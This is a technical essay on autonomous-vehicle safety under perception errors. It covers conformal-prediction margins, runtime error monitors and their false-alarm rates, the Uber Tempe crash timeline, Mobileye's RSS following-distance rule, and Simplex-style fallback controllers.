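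### Paying for errors with distance and speed

Rules for safe distances depend on measured positions and speeds. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to one such set of rules, warns that perception errors can make these measurements wrong and cites work on rules that tolerate such errors. The basic remedy is to add the largest expected error to every required distance.

Take the woman who steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at 40 km/h. If the vehicle reacts after t seconds and brakes at a steady rate a from speed v, it needs

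d = v · t + v² / (2a).

With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and comfortable braking at 2 m/s², the stopping distance is 5.6 + 30.9 = 36.4 metres, and the vehicle stops 3.6 metres short of her. Perception may place her two metres too far away, detect her half a second late, or both. The last column gives the speed at which the vehicle would still stop 3.6 metres short in each case.

| Perception error | Distance needed from 40 km/h | Speed that preserves the margin |
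|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 m | 40 km/h |
| Position two metres too far away | 38.4 m | 38.8 km/h |
| Detection half a second late | 42.0 m | 36.8 km/h |
| Both | 44.0 m | 35.7 km/h |

In the last two rows, a vehicle that kept to 40 km/h would have to brake harder than is comfortable. Slowing by 4.3 km/h in advance compensates for both errors but makes the drive along that stretch take 12% longer. This adds little to the whole journey if the planner slows only beside parked cars and busy pavements. A detection two seconds late would require slowing to 29 km/h. Late detection also uses up more distance at higher speeds, since a vehicle travels 10 metres in half a second at 72 km/h, compared with 5.6 metres at 40 km/h.

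The planner can leave room for perception errors only if someone has estimated their size. Czarnecki and Salay therefore propose safety requirements that limit perception uncertainty for each driving situation. Hoss and colleagues describe a corresponding test based on the safe-distance rules. Testers compare the actions the rules permit given the system's perception with the actions the rules permit given a reference description of the scene. An action permitted only given the system's perception is potentially dangerous, and wider margins rule out such actions.

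### Error bounds from past errors

Conformal prediction is a way to calculate a margin from past errors. Developers collect n cases in which they know both where the software predicted a pedestrian would be and where she actually went. They sort the errors from smallest to largest. To cover the next case with probability 1 − α, they use the error with rank

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 cases and a target of 95%, this is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 1.2 metres, the planner keeps the vehicle at least 1.2 metres from each predicted position.

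If the new case comes from the same mix as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the smallest 95. Developers don't need to know how the network works or how its errors are distributed. But very strong guarantees need a lot of data. A 99.99% guarantee needs at least 9,999 cases, and with exactly that many, the margin equals the largest error recorded.

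The 95% is also an average over all conditions. If 90% of the cases are from daytime, the margin might cover 99% of daytime cases but only 59% of nighttime cases and still average 95%. Developers can calculate separate margins for day and night if they have enough cases of each.

The main assumption is that future data resemble the calibration data. More precisely, the old and new cases must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *When Environments Shift* (2026) reports that the guarantees no longer hold once the surroundings change. It proposes observing a quantity such as traffic density while driving, using a learned model to generate artificial data for that density, and calculating new margins from those data. The resulting planner remained safe under various shifts in a simulator. On the road, the method would also need the chosen quantity to capture what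 has changed and the generated behaviour to be realistic.

A vehicle's own driving can change how pedestrians behave. If it starts passing them more closely, they move differently, so the old safety margin no longer holds. Planning with a new margin changes the driving, and pedestrians adapt again. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. Its method updates the driving policy in rounds and places a mathematical bound on how much each update can shift people's behaviour.

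Adaptive conformal prediction drops the exchangeability assumption and adjusts the margin during the drive, widening it after an error exceeds it and narrowing it when errors stay within it. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses this method because exchangeability rarely holds in real deployments. The guarantee applies only to the average over time. A 95% average over 1,000 steps allows 50 consecutive failures, so at ten steps a second the margin could be too small for five seconds in a row.

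### An agent with and without information about errors

If the software could detect when its perception was wrong, a planner might drive faster the rest of the time. *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues, 2025) tested this in the simulator CARLA. The agent was a small planner trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to favour those that earn more reward. The agent had to drive 150 metres along a straight road without hitting anyone. It could accelerate and brake but not steer, and the cars ahead braked periodically.

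The agent received a simplified view of the road from above. The researchers imitated perception errors by removing the nearest car ahead, both cars ahead, the car behind, or all vehicles from this view. In the mixed condition, these errors and correct views alternated at random, each lasting 50 to 400 time steps. The agent earned reward for speed, especially early in the run, and 100 points for finishing. It lost 50 points for a collision, for failing to set off or for exceeding 7,500 steps.

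One agent trained with correct perception. Two others trained in the mixed condition, and one of these also received an exact code for the current error. Each agent then drove 60 test runs per condition.

| | Trained with correct perception | Trained with errors, uninformed | Trained with errors, informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished with correct perception | 85% | 70% | 60% |
| Finished with mixed errors | 0% | 58% | 33% |
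| Average distance driven, mixed errors | 53 m | 133 m | 116 m |
| Average length of run, mixed errors | 552 steps | 3,818 steps | 2,516 steps |
| Share of actions that were braking, mixed errors | 22% | 70% | 57% |
| Average gap to the car ahead, mixed errors | 23 m | 38 m | 29 m |

Training with errors helped. The agent trained without them never finished a mixed run, while the uninformed agent, which trained with them, learned to keep its distance and finished 35 of 60.

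The benefit of the extra information is much less clear. Grabowsky and colleagues conclude that the informed agent adapts to the situation and generally completes its task faster while accounting for risks. It drove about 40% faster in the mixed condition, but it finished only 20 of 60 runs. Its shorter average run is also partly misleading, because collisions cut runs short. The agent may have finished so few runs because it closed the gap whenever its perception was correct and then reacted too slowly when a car disappeared from view. The researchers noticed such a delay in one example run.

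In these tests the agent received perfect information about the error, which no real monitor can supply. The informed agent might also perform better with other training runs or a different reward. The result is still a warning that a planner may use information about uncertainty to drive faster instead of more safely.

### What planning cannot absorb, and what caution costs

The hardest error for a planner to handle is a persistent, confident miss. If the detector never reports a pedestrian, the tracker has no track to continue, the eight-foot rule has no object to apply to, and conformal prediction has no position to put a margin around. In the CARLA experiment, the agent trained with correct perception hit the nearest car ahead every time that car was missing from its view. When the car was missing for the whole run, the uninformed agent finished 3% of runs and the informed agent finished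 none. The code indicated to the informed agent that a car was missing, but did not include the car's position or speed.

A wrong label reported with high confidence causes a similar problem. If perception labels a pedestrian as a road sign, the planner has no basis for predicting that she will move. The plan also doesn't protect against position errors larger than its margin.

A planner could guard against unseen people by always driving slowly, but the longer a person might go undetected, the closer to zero that speed must be. The uninformed agent came close to that extreme when all other vehicles were missing from its view. It braked in 95% of its actions, covered 46 of the 150 metres on average, and used nearly all the time allowed, which on a public road would have blocked the traffic behind it.

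Needless braking also increases the risk of being hit from behind. The NTSB reports that in the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's test vehicles were involved in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit them from behind. It does not say how many of these rear-end collisions followed unnecessary braking. Uber was worried enough about false alarms to delay emergency braking, and that delay contributed to how the Tempe crash unfolded.

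### The Tempe crash, second by second

The test vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) when its radar first detected the woman with the bicycle, roughly 107 metres ahead. The table shows the NTSB's timeline and the steady braking needed at each point to stop before reaching her, calculated from the recorded speeds and distances.

| Seconds before impact | Label and predicted path | Braking needed to stop | Missing strategy |
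|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the SUV's path | 1.8 m/s² | Avoidance: wrong label |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, stationary | 2.0 m/s² | Tolerance: no allowance for movement |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane | 2.7 m/s² | Tolerance: path based on the wrong label |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, stationary | 4.1 m/s² | Tolerance: earlier positions discarded |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, stationary, partly in the SUV's lane | 6.8 m/s² | Tolerance: plan to steer around her assumed she would stay put |
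| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the SUV's path | 8.4 m/s² | Mitigation: braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, in the SUV's path | Impossible | Mitigation: alarm and gradual slowing only |

Uber failed at avoidance before the trip began. Its vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators had reported that pedestrians occasionally crossed away from crosswalks. Yet Uber neither designed the software to handle such pedestrians nor restricted testing at night.

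The sensors tracked the woman until impact, so planning that allowed for perception errors could still have prevented the crash. But according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, whenever an object's label changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its path. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. It counted an unknown object as a possible obstacle only if the object was directly in the SUV's path.

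A tracker that kept her past positions each time her label changed could have estimated her sideways movement regardless of the label. The eight-foot rule might also have helped, because Uber's software could predict a crossing from the observed speed of an object that kept the label "pedestrian". The investigators do not report the detector's confidence, so it is unclear whether the rule would have applied, but the changing labels were a sign of uncertainty.

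Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes and to consider that pedestrians may cross anywhere. Uber then replayed the sensor data from the crash through the new version and reported that the software recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and began controlled braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This is good evidence that the vehicle could have tolerated the early errors, although Uber ran the test itself and the new version included other changes.

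The planner detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the collision could only be mitigated, not avoided. Uber had programmed the software to wait one second before emergency braking so that it could check for a false alarm or the operator could take over. The operator received no alert when this pause began. After the pause, the software was allowed to brake at up to 7 m/s² only if this would prevent the collision entirely. It would not, so the software sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown.

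Removing the pause alone would have reduced the impact speed only a little. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second, so reaching 7 m/s² from zero took 1.4 seconds. Even if braking had begun at once, the SUV would have hit the woman at roughly 30 to 35 mph instead of 39 mph. After the crash, Uber removed the pause, allowed braking that could reduce an impact but not prevent it, and quadrupled the build-up limit. It reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

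The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off when driving the car because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement and found that its system would have avoided the collision in 17, by slowing the SUV enough to give her time to walk clear, and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but the British research centre Thatcham Research repeated the situation on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

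With the Volvo's automatic emergency braking off and Uber's own emergency braking restricted, Uber relied on the operator. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's inadequate oversight of its operators as a contributing factor. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down six seconds before impact, just before the radar detected the pedestrian, and looked up with about one second left.

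## Detecting errors while the vehicle is driving

A second channel can mask an error by outvoting it, but in many designs the vehicle must first detect the error and then switch to another channel or to a fallback, which is a simpler component or manoeuvre. A monitor detects errors by assessing, during the drive, whether a component's output is trustworthy.

An error detector has to raise its alarm early. Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at 40 km/h, and the camera network misses her but a lidar channel detects her. Including a half-second reaction time, a comfortable stop takes 36.4 metres and an emergency stop at 8 m/s² takes 13.3 metres. The vehicle can stop comfortably only if the alarm comes within 0.3 seconds of her stepping out. Emergency braking can still prevent the collision if the alarm comes within 2.4 seconds. After that, braking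 can only reduce the impact speed.

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveys monitors that examine a network's inputs, internal values, outputs or data from other sources. The survey found the published results too contradictory to determine which methods work best. In an earlier benchmark, several methods performed poorly despite good results in their original papers.

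### Confidence scores

The simplest monitor uses the confidence score that a detector assigns to each bounding box. The score is calibrated if it matches how often the detector is right. In Burton's example, about 80% of the detections with a score of 0.8 should be correct.

Neural networks tend to be overconfident. Their last step, called softmax, turns raw outputs into numbers that add up to 1, but these numbers need not be true probabilities. Temperature scaling corrects them after training by dividing each raw output z by a constant T:

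p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ e^(z_j/T).

If the raw outputs are 4 for "pedestrian" and 1 for "litter bin", the network assigns 95% confidence to "pedestrian". If only 82% of such objects are pedestrians, setting the temperature T to 2 lowers the confidence to match. The label stays the same, so calibration helps the planner identify doubtful labels but does not correct wrong ones.

A low confidence score can warn that a detected object is mislabelled or isn't there, but it can't warn of a pedestrian the detector missed, because object detectors give no explicit estimate of uncertainty for the areas outside their detections (*Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, 2025).

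Confidence scores that are calibrated in clear weather may be wrong in fog. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses a study in which recalibration improved a detector's scores on foggy street scenes, but fog still made its boxes less accurate. In another study, a detector tested on driving images from a different collection than its training images erred mostly by missing objects. Both studies set their thresholds on data from the training conditions, so neither can guarantee a miss rate in new conditions. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) proposes adjusting the scores according to how densely the training data cover similar objects, because badly calibrated scores can also cause errors in the tracker and planner.

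Another way to estimate uncertainty is to run the network many times, each time with a different random set of neurons switched off, and see how much the outputs vary. Mohseni and colleagues cite a steering network that needed 128 runs per estimate. If one run took 5 milliseconds and the computer did them in sequence, the vehicle would travel 7 metres at 40 km/h before the estimate was ready.

### Inputs unlike the training data

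A neural network is more likely to err on inputs unlike its training data, so many monitors check for such inputs. One common tool is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It learns to do this well for images like those it was trained on. If the reconstruction of a new image differs too much from the original, the monitor raises an alarm.

Inputs can be unfamiliar in several ways. Ferreira and colleagues mention a dog, for which a network may have no category, and an overturned truck, which belongs to a known category but looks unusual. Fog and sensor noise change the whole image. Ordinary image processing can detect water droplets on a lens or poor light, but it tends to miss the dog and the truck, which autoencoders are more likely to detect.

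But detecting unfamiliar inputs doesn't catch every error. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulated a perfect novelty detector, which rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one, and paired it with image classifiers in 54 tests. Even where the unfamiliar images showed objects from unknown categories, the detector let through more than 7% of the classifiers' errors in most tests, because the classifiers also erred on familiar images. One network misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it was trained on.

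A monitor can also raise needless alarms. After moderate brightening, one classifier still got 80% of the images right, compared with 94% before. A monitor that rejected all the brightened images would discard four correct outputs for every wrong one. These tests used small photographs of single objects, so the percentages do not carry over to driving, but there too a changed image does not always lead to a wrong output.

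Object detection adds a further difficulty because many novelty detectors can only assess objects that already have a bounding box. Such a detector misses a wardrobe on the road if the object detector has not drawn a box around it. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) shows that two standard scores for novelty detectors do not count unknown objects that a system ignores altogether, so a system can score well despite missing them.

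*Detecting What Matters* (2025) instead trains a 3D detector to classify objects as harmful or harmless. Its accuracy for harmful objects fell from 0.79 to 0.715 on a test set that included unfamiliar objects. This drop is fairly small, but it might have been larger if the test set had not also contained familiar objects.

### Disagreement between channels

Comparing two perception channels, such as camera and radar, can reveal an object that a network has missed despite reporting high confidence, which the network's confidence score alone can't do. Burton suggests searching radar data for objects that a camera network may have overlooked. The comparison can't reveal an error that both channels share.

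In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) built a comparison of this kind and a monitor for unfamiliar scenes into a Volkswagen ID.3 at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany. A lidar usually has a longer range and a wider field of view than a camera, so comparing every object would produce many unimportant alarms. Their "Function Monitor" compares only objects inside a zone around the car, which it calculates from the car's speed, steering angle, braking distance and size. It raises an alarm if two networks' estimates of an object's class, distance or dimensions differ by more than limits taken from a hazard analysis.

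For the test, the team went to a car park and put a box with a poster of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera network classified the poster as a truck. The lidar network assigned it no class, and the sensor returned only sparse points. When the poster entered the zone, the monitor raised an alarm and the vehicle made an emergency stop.

The full design has several networks and excludes any that disagrees with the majority. When only two networks disagree, there is no majority, so the monitor could not have determined which one to exclude. Stopping was still reasonable because there was a box in the road. The programmed obstacle detector that Salay and Czarnecki propose might also have stopped the car, without comparing labels.

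The second experiment tested the "Anomaly Monitor", which looks for unfamiliar scenes in the camera image. A person lay on the ground in front of the car. The training data included pedestrians, but none lying down. The monitor flagged the person as an anomaly, the car made an emergency stop, and the system saved the sensor data. The team retrained the perception network with these data and repeated the scene. This time the network recognised the person as a pedestrian and the monitor raised no alarm.

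This demonstrates well how an alarm can lead to a repair. It is weaker evidence of learning in general, because the network only had to recognise the same kind of scene in the same place, not a different person on a dark road. Once the alarm is gone, the person's safety depends on normal detection and planning.

Both scenes were staged, and Aslam and colleagues describe the evaluation as qualitative. They give no detection or false-alarm rates, and they tested each monitor separately. The design also includes a fallback without learning, which groups lidar points into clusters and applies fixed size rules, fitting rectangles to vehicles and cylinders to pedestrians. After an anomaly alarm, the car is meant to switch to this fallback and either continue with restrictions or stop in a controlled way, but the team has not yet tested the switch. The alarms in the tests led to emergency stops,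 so the tests showed detection followed by mitigation, not tolerance.

### Checks against physics, maps and earlier frames

Some outputs are implausible whatever the other sensors report. A pedestrian who moves five metres between frames a tenth of a second apart would be running at 180 km/h. A car detected where the map shows a building is probably a reflection or a positioning error, unless the map is out of date. An object that keeps changing from vehicle to bicycle and back, as in the Tempe crash, is suspicious even if each label is plausible on its own.

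*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a monitor that checks rules during driving, such as the rule that objects should not vanish in plain view. In one case it raised an alarm because a nearby pedestrian it had been tracking disappeared from the perception output without leaving the area. The monitor caught 29 of 31 silent failures and raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios.

Both figures are uncertain because the samples were small. With 31 failures, the true detection rate could be as low as about 79%. The paper puts the upper limit on false alarms at 3.6% of scenarios. If a scenario lasted 30 seconds, that limit would allow one false alarm every 14 minutes. The paper attributes the missed failures partly to a gap in the rules, whose first version concentrated on confidence and consistency.

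A rule about vanishing objects has no effect if the detector never found the pedestrian. Plausibility checks also can't catch an error that looks sensible, such as reporting a stationary bin where a child is standing still. Burton considers isolated errors easier to filter than consecutive ones, and ghost objects easier to detect than missed ones. He thinks there may be no effective check during driving for some kinds of miss, which makes avoiding them more important.

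### Checks on the operational design domain

A vehicle can also monitor its driving conditions instead of its outputs. Speed, location, road type and time of day are easy to compare with the limits of the ODD. According to Mohseni and colleagues, monitors in conventional software already use fixed rules to detect when a system leaves its ODD. Weather is harder to judge, but a rain sensor, a thermometer and a check for droplets on the lens are enough in many cases.

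Checking whether the vehicle is within its operational design domain (ODD) gives it time to respond. It can slow down at the first heavy rain, before a detector has missed anyone. But an ODD check cannot recognise an error that occurs in permitted conditions. Ferreira and colleagues consider input checks effective when developers have defined the ODD clearly and the network is reliably free of errors inside it. Developers can define an ODD clearly, but making the network that reliable is much harder and would leave little need for the other monitors.

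### Why most alarms may be false

Dangerous errors are rare, so even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one scene in 10,000 contains a dangerous error, and the monitor catches 90% of these errors but raises a false alarm in 1% of the other scenes. In a million scenes, it would catch 90 of the 100 dangerous errors and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
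|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous error | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No dangerous error | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are real, or 0.9%. In general, if p is the share of scenes with a dangerous error, r the share of these errors that the monitor catches and f its false-alarm rate, then

share of real alarms = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f).

If each scene lasts ten seconds, a dangerous error occurs about every 28 hours and a false alarm about every 17 minutes. With 111 false alarms for every real one, the vehicle can't brake hard at each alarm without annoying its passengers and endangering the traffic behind. It might ease off the accelerator instead, but that may be too weak a response to a real error. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000 scenes.

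The monitor that Yatbaz and colleagues built for a lidar detector uses statistics of the network's internal values, such as their mean and maximum, over four successive frames. When set to catch 95% of the frames with an error, it also flagged 76% of the frames without one. Errors were common in this test, at 15% of frames, yet only about 18% of the alarms would have been real, so an alarm made an error only slightly more likely than it already was. When set to catch 99% of the errors, every version of the monitor flagged more than 90% of the error-free frames.

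Many of the real alarms would also be unnecessary, because the monitor flags any missed road user in the corridor ahead, and most of the deviations that Kaul and colleagues examined were not critical. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend using their monitor alongside other sources of evidence rather than as an alarm on its own.

The usual way to reduce false alarms is to require an alarm in several frames in a row. If the same figures apply to each frame instead of each scene, and errors last while false alarms are independent, requiring three alarms in a row cuts the false-alarm rate from 1% to one in a million. The monitor still catches 73% of errors within their first three frames, and almost 99% of its alarms are real. At ten frames a second, waiting for two more frames takes 0.2 seconds, during which a vehicle at 40 km/h travels 2.2 metres.

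However, false alarms are often not independent. A wet road that triggers a false alarm in one frame will probably trigger another in the next. If only a tenth of the false alarms last for three frames, the share of alarms that are real drops to about 7%.

*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) tested a persistence rule on Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator. The monitor reads the outputs of perception, prediction, planning and control, and estimates whether a collision will occur within three seconds. Its threshold was set for a false-alarm rate of 5% or 1% per frame. The highway test had 25 runs that ended in a collision and 50 that did not. The last column is calculated from the published precision figures.

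| Target false-alarm rate | Frames in a row | Collisions with an alarm | Safe runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 25 of 25 | 42 of 50 |
| 5% | 3 | 25 of 25 | 39 of 50 |
| 1% | 1 | 21 of 25 | 30 of 50 |
| 1% | 3 | 16 of 25 | 19 of 50 |

Persistence barely helped at the looser setting, which suggests that many false alarms lasted several frames. At the stricter setting it removed 11 false alarms but missed five more collisions. The runs averaged about 22 seconds, so each gave hundreds of chances for a false alarm, even at a low rate per frame.

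The monitor gave useful warning times, with a median of 4.2 seconds on the highway and 2.8 seconds at a junction. A conventional rule based on time to collision caught none of the highway collisions and gave only 1.1 seconds of warning at the junction. But an alarm at any point in a run counted as a catch, so with this many false alarms, some catches may have happened by chance. A third of the highway runs ended in a collision. Collisions are much rarer on real roads, so a far smaller share of the alarms there would be real.

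### When the monitor has the same blind spots

If developers train a learned monitor on the same images as the detector, it may classify as normal exactly the inputs that the detector gets wrong. A monitor that reads the detector's internal values has a similar problem, since it cannot flag a missed pedestrian who leaves no trace in those values. One objection to such a monitor is therefore that it works best on the least important errors.

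One reply is that the monitor's task is easier than finding pedestrians, because it only has to recognise circumstances in which the detector tends to miss them, such as a crowded scene with few lidar points. The results from Yatbaz and colleagues partly support this. Their monitor did better than chance, but it separated good frames from bad ones poorly at high detection rates.

Developers can also make the monitor more independent of the model. Ferreira and colleagues favour separating the two, partly because safety specialists can then design the monitor without inheriting the model developers' assumptions. They acknowledge that a monitor that uses only the input image has no information about the particular network's weaknesses, which can differ even between networks trained on the same data. A fixed rule or a second kind of sensor avoids sharing training data with the model, but it catches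 only what the rule covers or the sensor can register.

A third possibility is to correct the monitor's blind spots directly. Guérin and colleagues removed the images that a classifier had got wrong from the data that defined "normal" for its monitor. The share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, with no visible loss of precision. Cheng and colleagues searched for simulated situations that their monitor misjudged and retrained it on them. At the looser setting, the retrained monitor caught 31% of the dangerous frames it had previously missed on the highway and 48% of those at the junction, but it still missed more than half in both places.

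The objection therefore holds for monitors whose developers report only an average detection rate. The relevant figure is how often the monitor catches the dangerous errors that this detector makes on the road. By the 3/n rule, engineers would have to observe about 60 such errors, with the monitor catching every one, to show that it misses fewer than one in 20. At one dangerous error every 28 hours, that would take almost 1,700 hours of driving.

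## Mitigation: overriding, slowing and stopping the vehicle

When a monitor raises an alarm, the vehicle's possible responses range from correcting a single command to abandoning the trip. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on these responses and separates methods that continue the trip from methods that end it. To justify continuing, engineers have to show that some available command will always keep the vehicle in a safe state. Ending the trip requires showing that the vehicle will safely reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable and usually stopped state.

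### Blocking unsafe commands

The mildest response is to correct a command before the vehicle carries it out. Engineers define a safety envelope, a set of states they consider safe. A programmed filter checks whether the planner's next command would take the vehicle outside the envelope and, if so, replaces that command with the closest one that would keep the vehicle inside.

A filter that acted only at the edge of the envelope would brake abruptly. Many filters therefore limit how fast the vehicle may approach the edge. Let B be the distance the vehicle has to spare beyond the safe gap to the car ahead. At each time step k, the filter requires

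B(k+1) ≥ (1 − γ) · B(k),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.05 and ten steps a second, a vehicle with 10 metres to spare may use up at most half a metre in the next step, which allows it to close in at 5 m/s. With 2 metres to spare, it may close in at only 1 m/s.

Filters of this kind are well suited to catching planner errors. If a learned planner proposes a left turn across an oncoming car that perception has correctly detected, the filter can reject the turn without information about how the planner works. But Zheng and colleagues point out that the filter is only as reliable as its model of the vehicle and the road. A filter that assumes dry asphalt will approve commands that are unsafe on ice. They also report that a planner may not learn to drive well if a filter corrects its errors throughout training.

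### Mobileye's rule for following distance

The best-known envelope for road vehicles is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Mobileye published in 2017. It turns five common-sense rules into mathematics, beginning with "do not hit someone from behind". For a car following another in the same lane, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* gives the minimum safe gap as

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a_acc·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_acc)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max),

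or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f that of the front car. The response time of the rear car is ρ, and a_acc is the most it might accelerate during that time. After responding, the rear car brakes at b_min or harder. The front car brakes at no more than b_max.

The first two terms are the distance the rear car travels before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a_acc = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². These values are illustrative, since Mobileye argues that regulators should set them. Then

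d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres,

or about two seconds of driving. The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 40 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or harder | 22 m |
| Front car may brake at up to 10 m/s² | 45 m |
| Rear car takes 1 second to respond | 57 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 65 m |

The last row corresponds to an infinite b_max, which would make every car treat the one ahead as a stationary object. Mobileye rejects this because traffic could not flow normally. Regulators who choose b_max must therefore decide which rare events the envelope will not cover, such as a front car that stops instantly when it hits a fallen load. Even then, the rear car could avoid a collision by braking harder than the required minimum of 4 m/s². At 8 m/s², it would stop in 35 metres, within the 40-metre gap.

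Once the gap has become too small and the response time has passed, RSS requires the rear car to brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions is by induction. The car starts with a safe gap, and whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the required braking prevents a collision until the gap is safe again. The same argument then applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe. When several cars are nearby, the software calculates an acceleration limit for each and applies the strictest.

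*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the rule for cars driving in the same direction and for cars driving towards each other, which share responsibility for avoiding a collision. *Vision Zero* (2019) adapts RSS to driver assistance, where a human drives and the car brakes preventively. This adaptation guarantees safety only when all road users comply with the rules.

### Envelopes and faulty perception

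The main objection to relying on such an envelope is that the proof assumes the measured distances and speeds are correct. If the detector misses the car ahead, the software has no gap to calculate, so the filter approves every command. A wrong measurement is less serious but still dangerous. If the perception system measures the front car's speed as 20 m/s when it is 15 m/s, the filter accepts a gap of 40 metres, although the formula requires 51 metres at the true speed.

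Salay and Czarnecki say a safety envelope aims to guarantee safety, with an error rate of zero. That aim is realistic for the rule itself, but not for a vehicle whose envelope takes its inputs from a learned detector. Zheng and colleagues call determining how much of a filter's guarantee remains when perception is uncertain a critical open challenge.

Mobileye answers this with its redundant sensing. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) also gives the override its own sensors, developed from those in cars' existing emergency braking systems. Uber had switched off one such system, Volvo's emergency braking, before the Tempe crash.

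This answers the objection well, but only in part. Törngren and colleagues warn that simpler, more defensive perception may introduce new hazards through false alarms, and they assume that it cannot make up for every weakness of the main system. An envelope with its own sensors protects against planner errors and against objects that the main sensors miss but its own detect.

### Simplex: a simple controller in reserve

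Correcting single commands is not enough when the complex controller has become unreliable altogether. In the Simplex design, a complex, high-performance controller drives while the vehicle stays inside an envelope, and a simple, verified controller takes over before the vehicle leaves it. Engineers can concentrate their strictest checks on the simple controller and the switch rather than prove that a large neural network is safe.

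The vehicle has to switch to the simple backup controller while that controller can still succeed. Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 40 km/h towards a stopped car, the backup brakes at 8 m/s², and switching takes 0.2 seconds. The vehicle covers 2.2 metres during the switch and 7.7 metres while braking, so the switch must begin at least 9.9 metres away. If it begins at 8 metres, the vehicle will hit the car at about 20 km/h even if the backup works exactly as verified.

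Törngren and colleagues extend Simplex to a whole driving system. Their supervisor has one part that decides when to take over and another that plans a safe manoeuvre. The planning part runs continuously so it is ready when needed. The supervisor checks the main system's internal behaviour, for example by comparing its planned path with the car's actual path. It also checks the traffic situation and takes over if the estimated risk rises too high. The main system, in turn, monitors a regular signal that shows the supervisor is still working. If the supervisor fails, the car should end its trip safely because it no longer has a backup.

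A supervisor that checks only for imminent collisions will miss some errors. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated vehicle faulty high-level commands, such as routes that skipped a required checkpoint or entered a restricted area. Over 108 runs, the vehicle completed its mission about 44% of the time, with or without a Simplex safety layer. The layer did not reject the commands because they were locally safe. When they added a check that predicted whether the mission could still succeed, the completion rate rose to 73%.

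They designed both the faults and the check, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to other systems. But the type of error is realistic, because a Waymo vehicle that drives between cones into a closed freeway lane may have plenty of empty road ahead, and a collision check would let it continue.

### Slowing down and carrying on

A vehicle whose perception has become less reliable can often continue at lower speed or with fewer functions. It might stop changing lanes, for example, or drive more cautiously while low sun shines into its cameras. Slowing from 40 to 30 km/h shortens an emergency stop from 13.3 to 8.5 metres, including half a second of reaction time, and reduces the energy of an impact without braking by 44%.

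Zheng and colleagues describe a filter that widens its safety margin as perception becomes more uncertain, instead of switching abruptly to a fallback. The ride is smoother, but the margin will be too small if the software underestimates its uncertainty. Other methods add imaginary obstacles to the area that a failed sensor no longer covers, so the planner accounts for someone who might be there.

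Whether the vehicle should continue or end its trip depends on the road. Suppose heavy rain reduces the distance at which the vehicle can reliably detect obstacles to 20 metres. If it takes half a second to react and then brakes at a comfortable 2 m/s², it can drive no faster than 29 km/h to stop within that distance. That speed is acceptable on a residential street, but on a motorway it would endanger the traffic behind, so the vehicle should leave the motorway or stop in a protected place.

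Slowing also does not help if the vehicle should not enter the area at all, as in the flooding case behind Waymo's May 2026 recall. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) quotes the regulator's warning that entering a flooded road can cause a loss of control.

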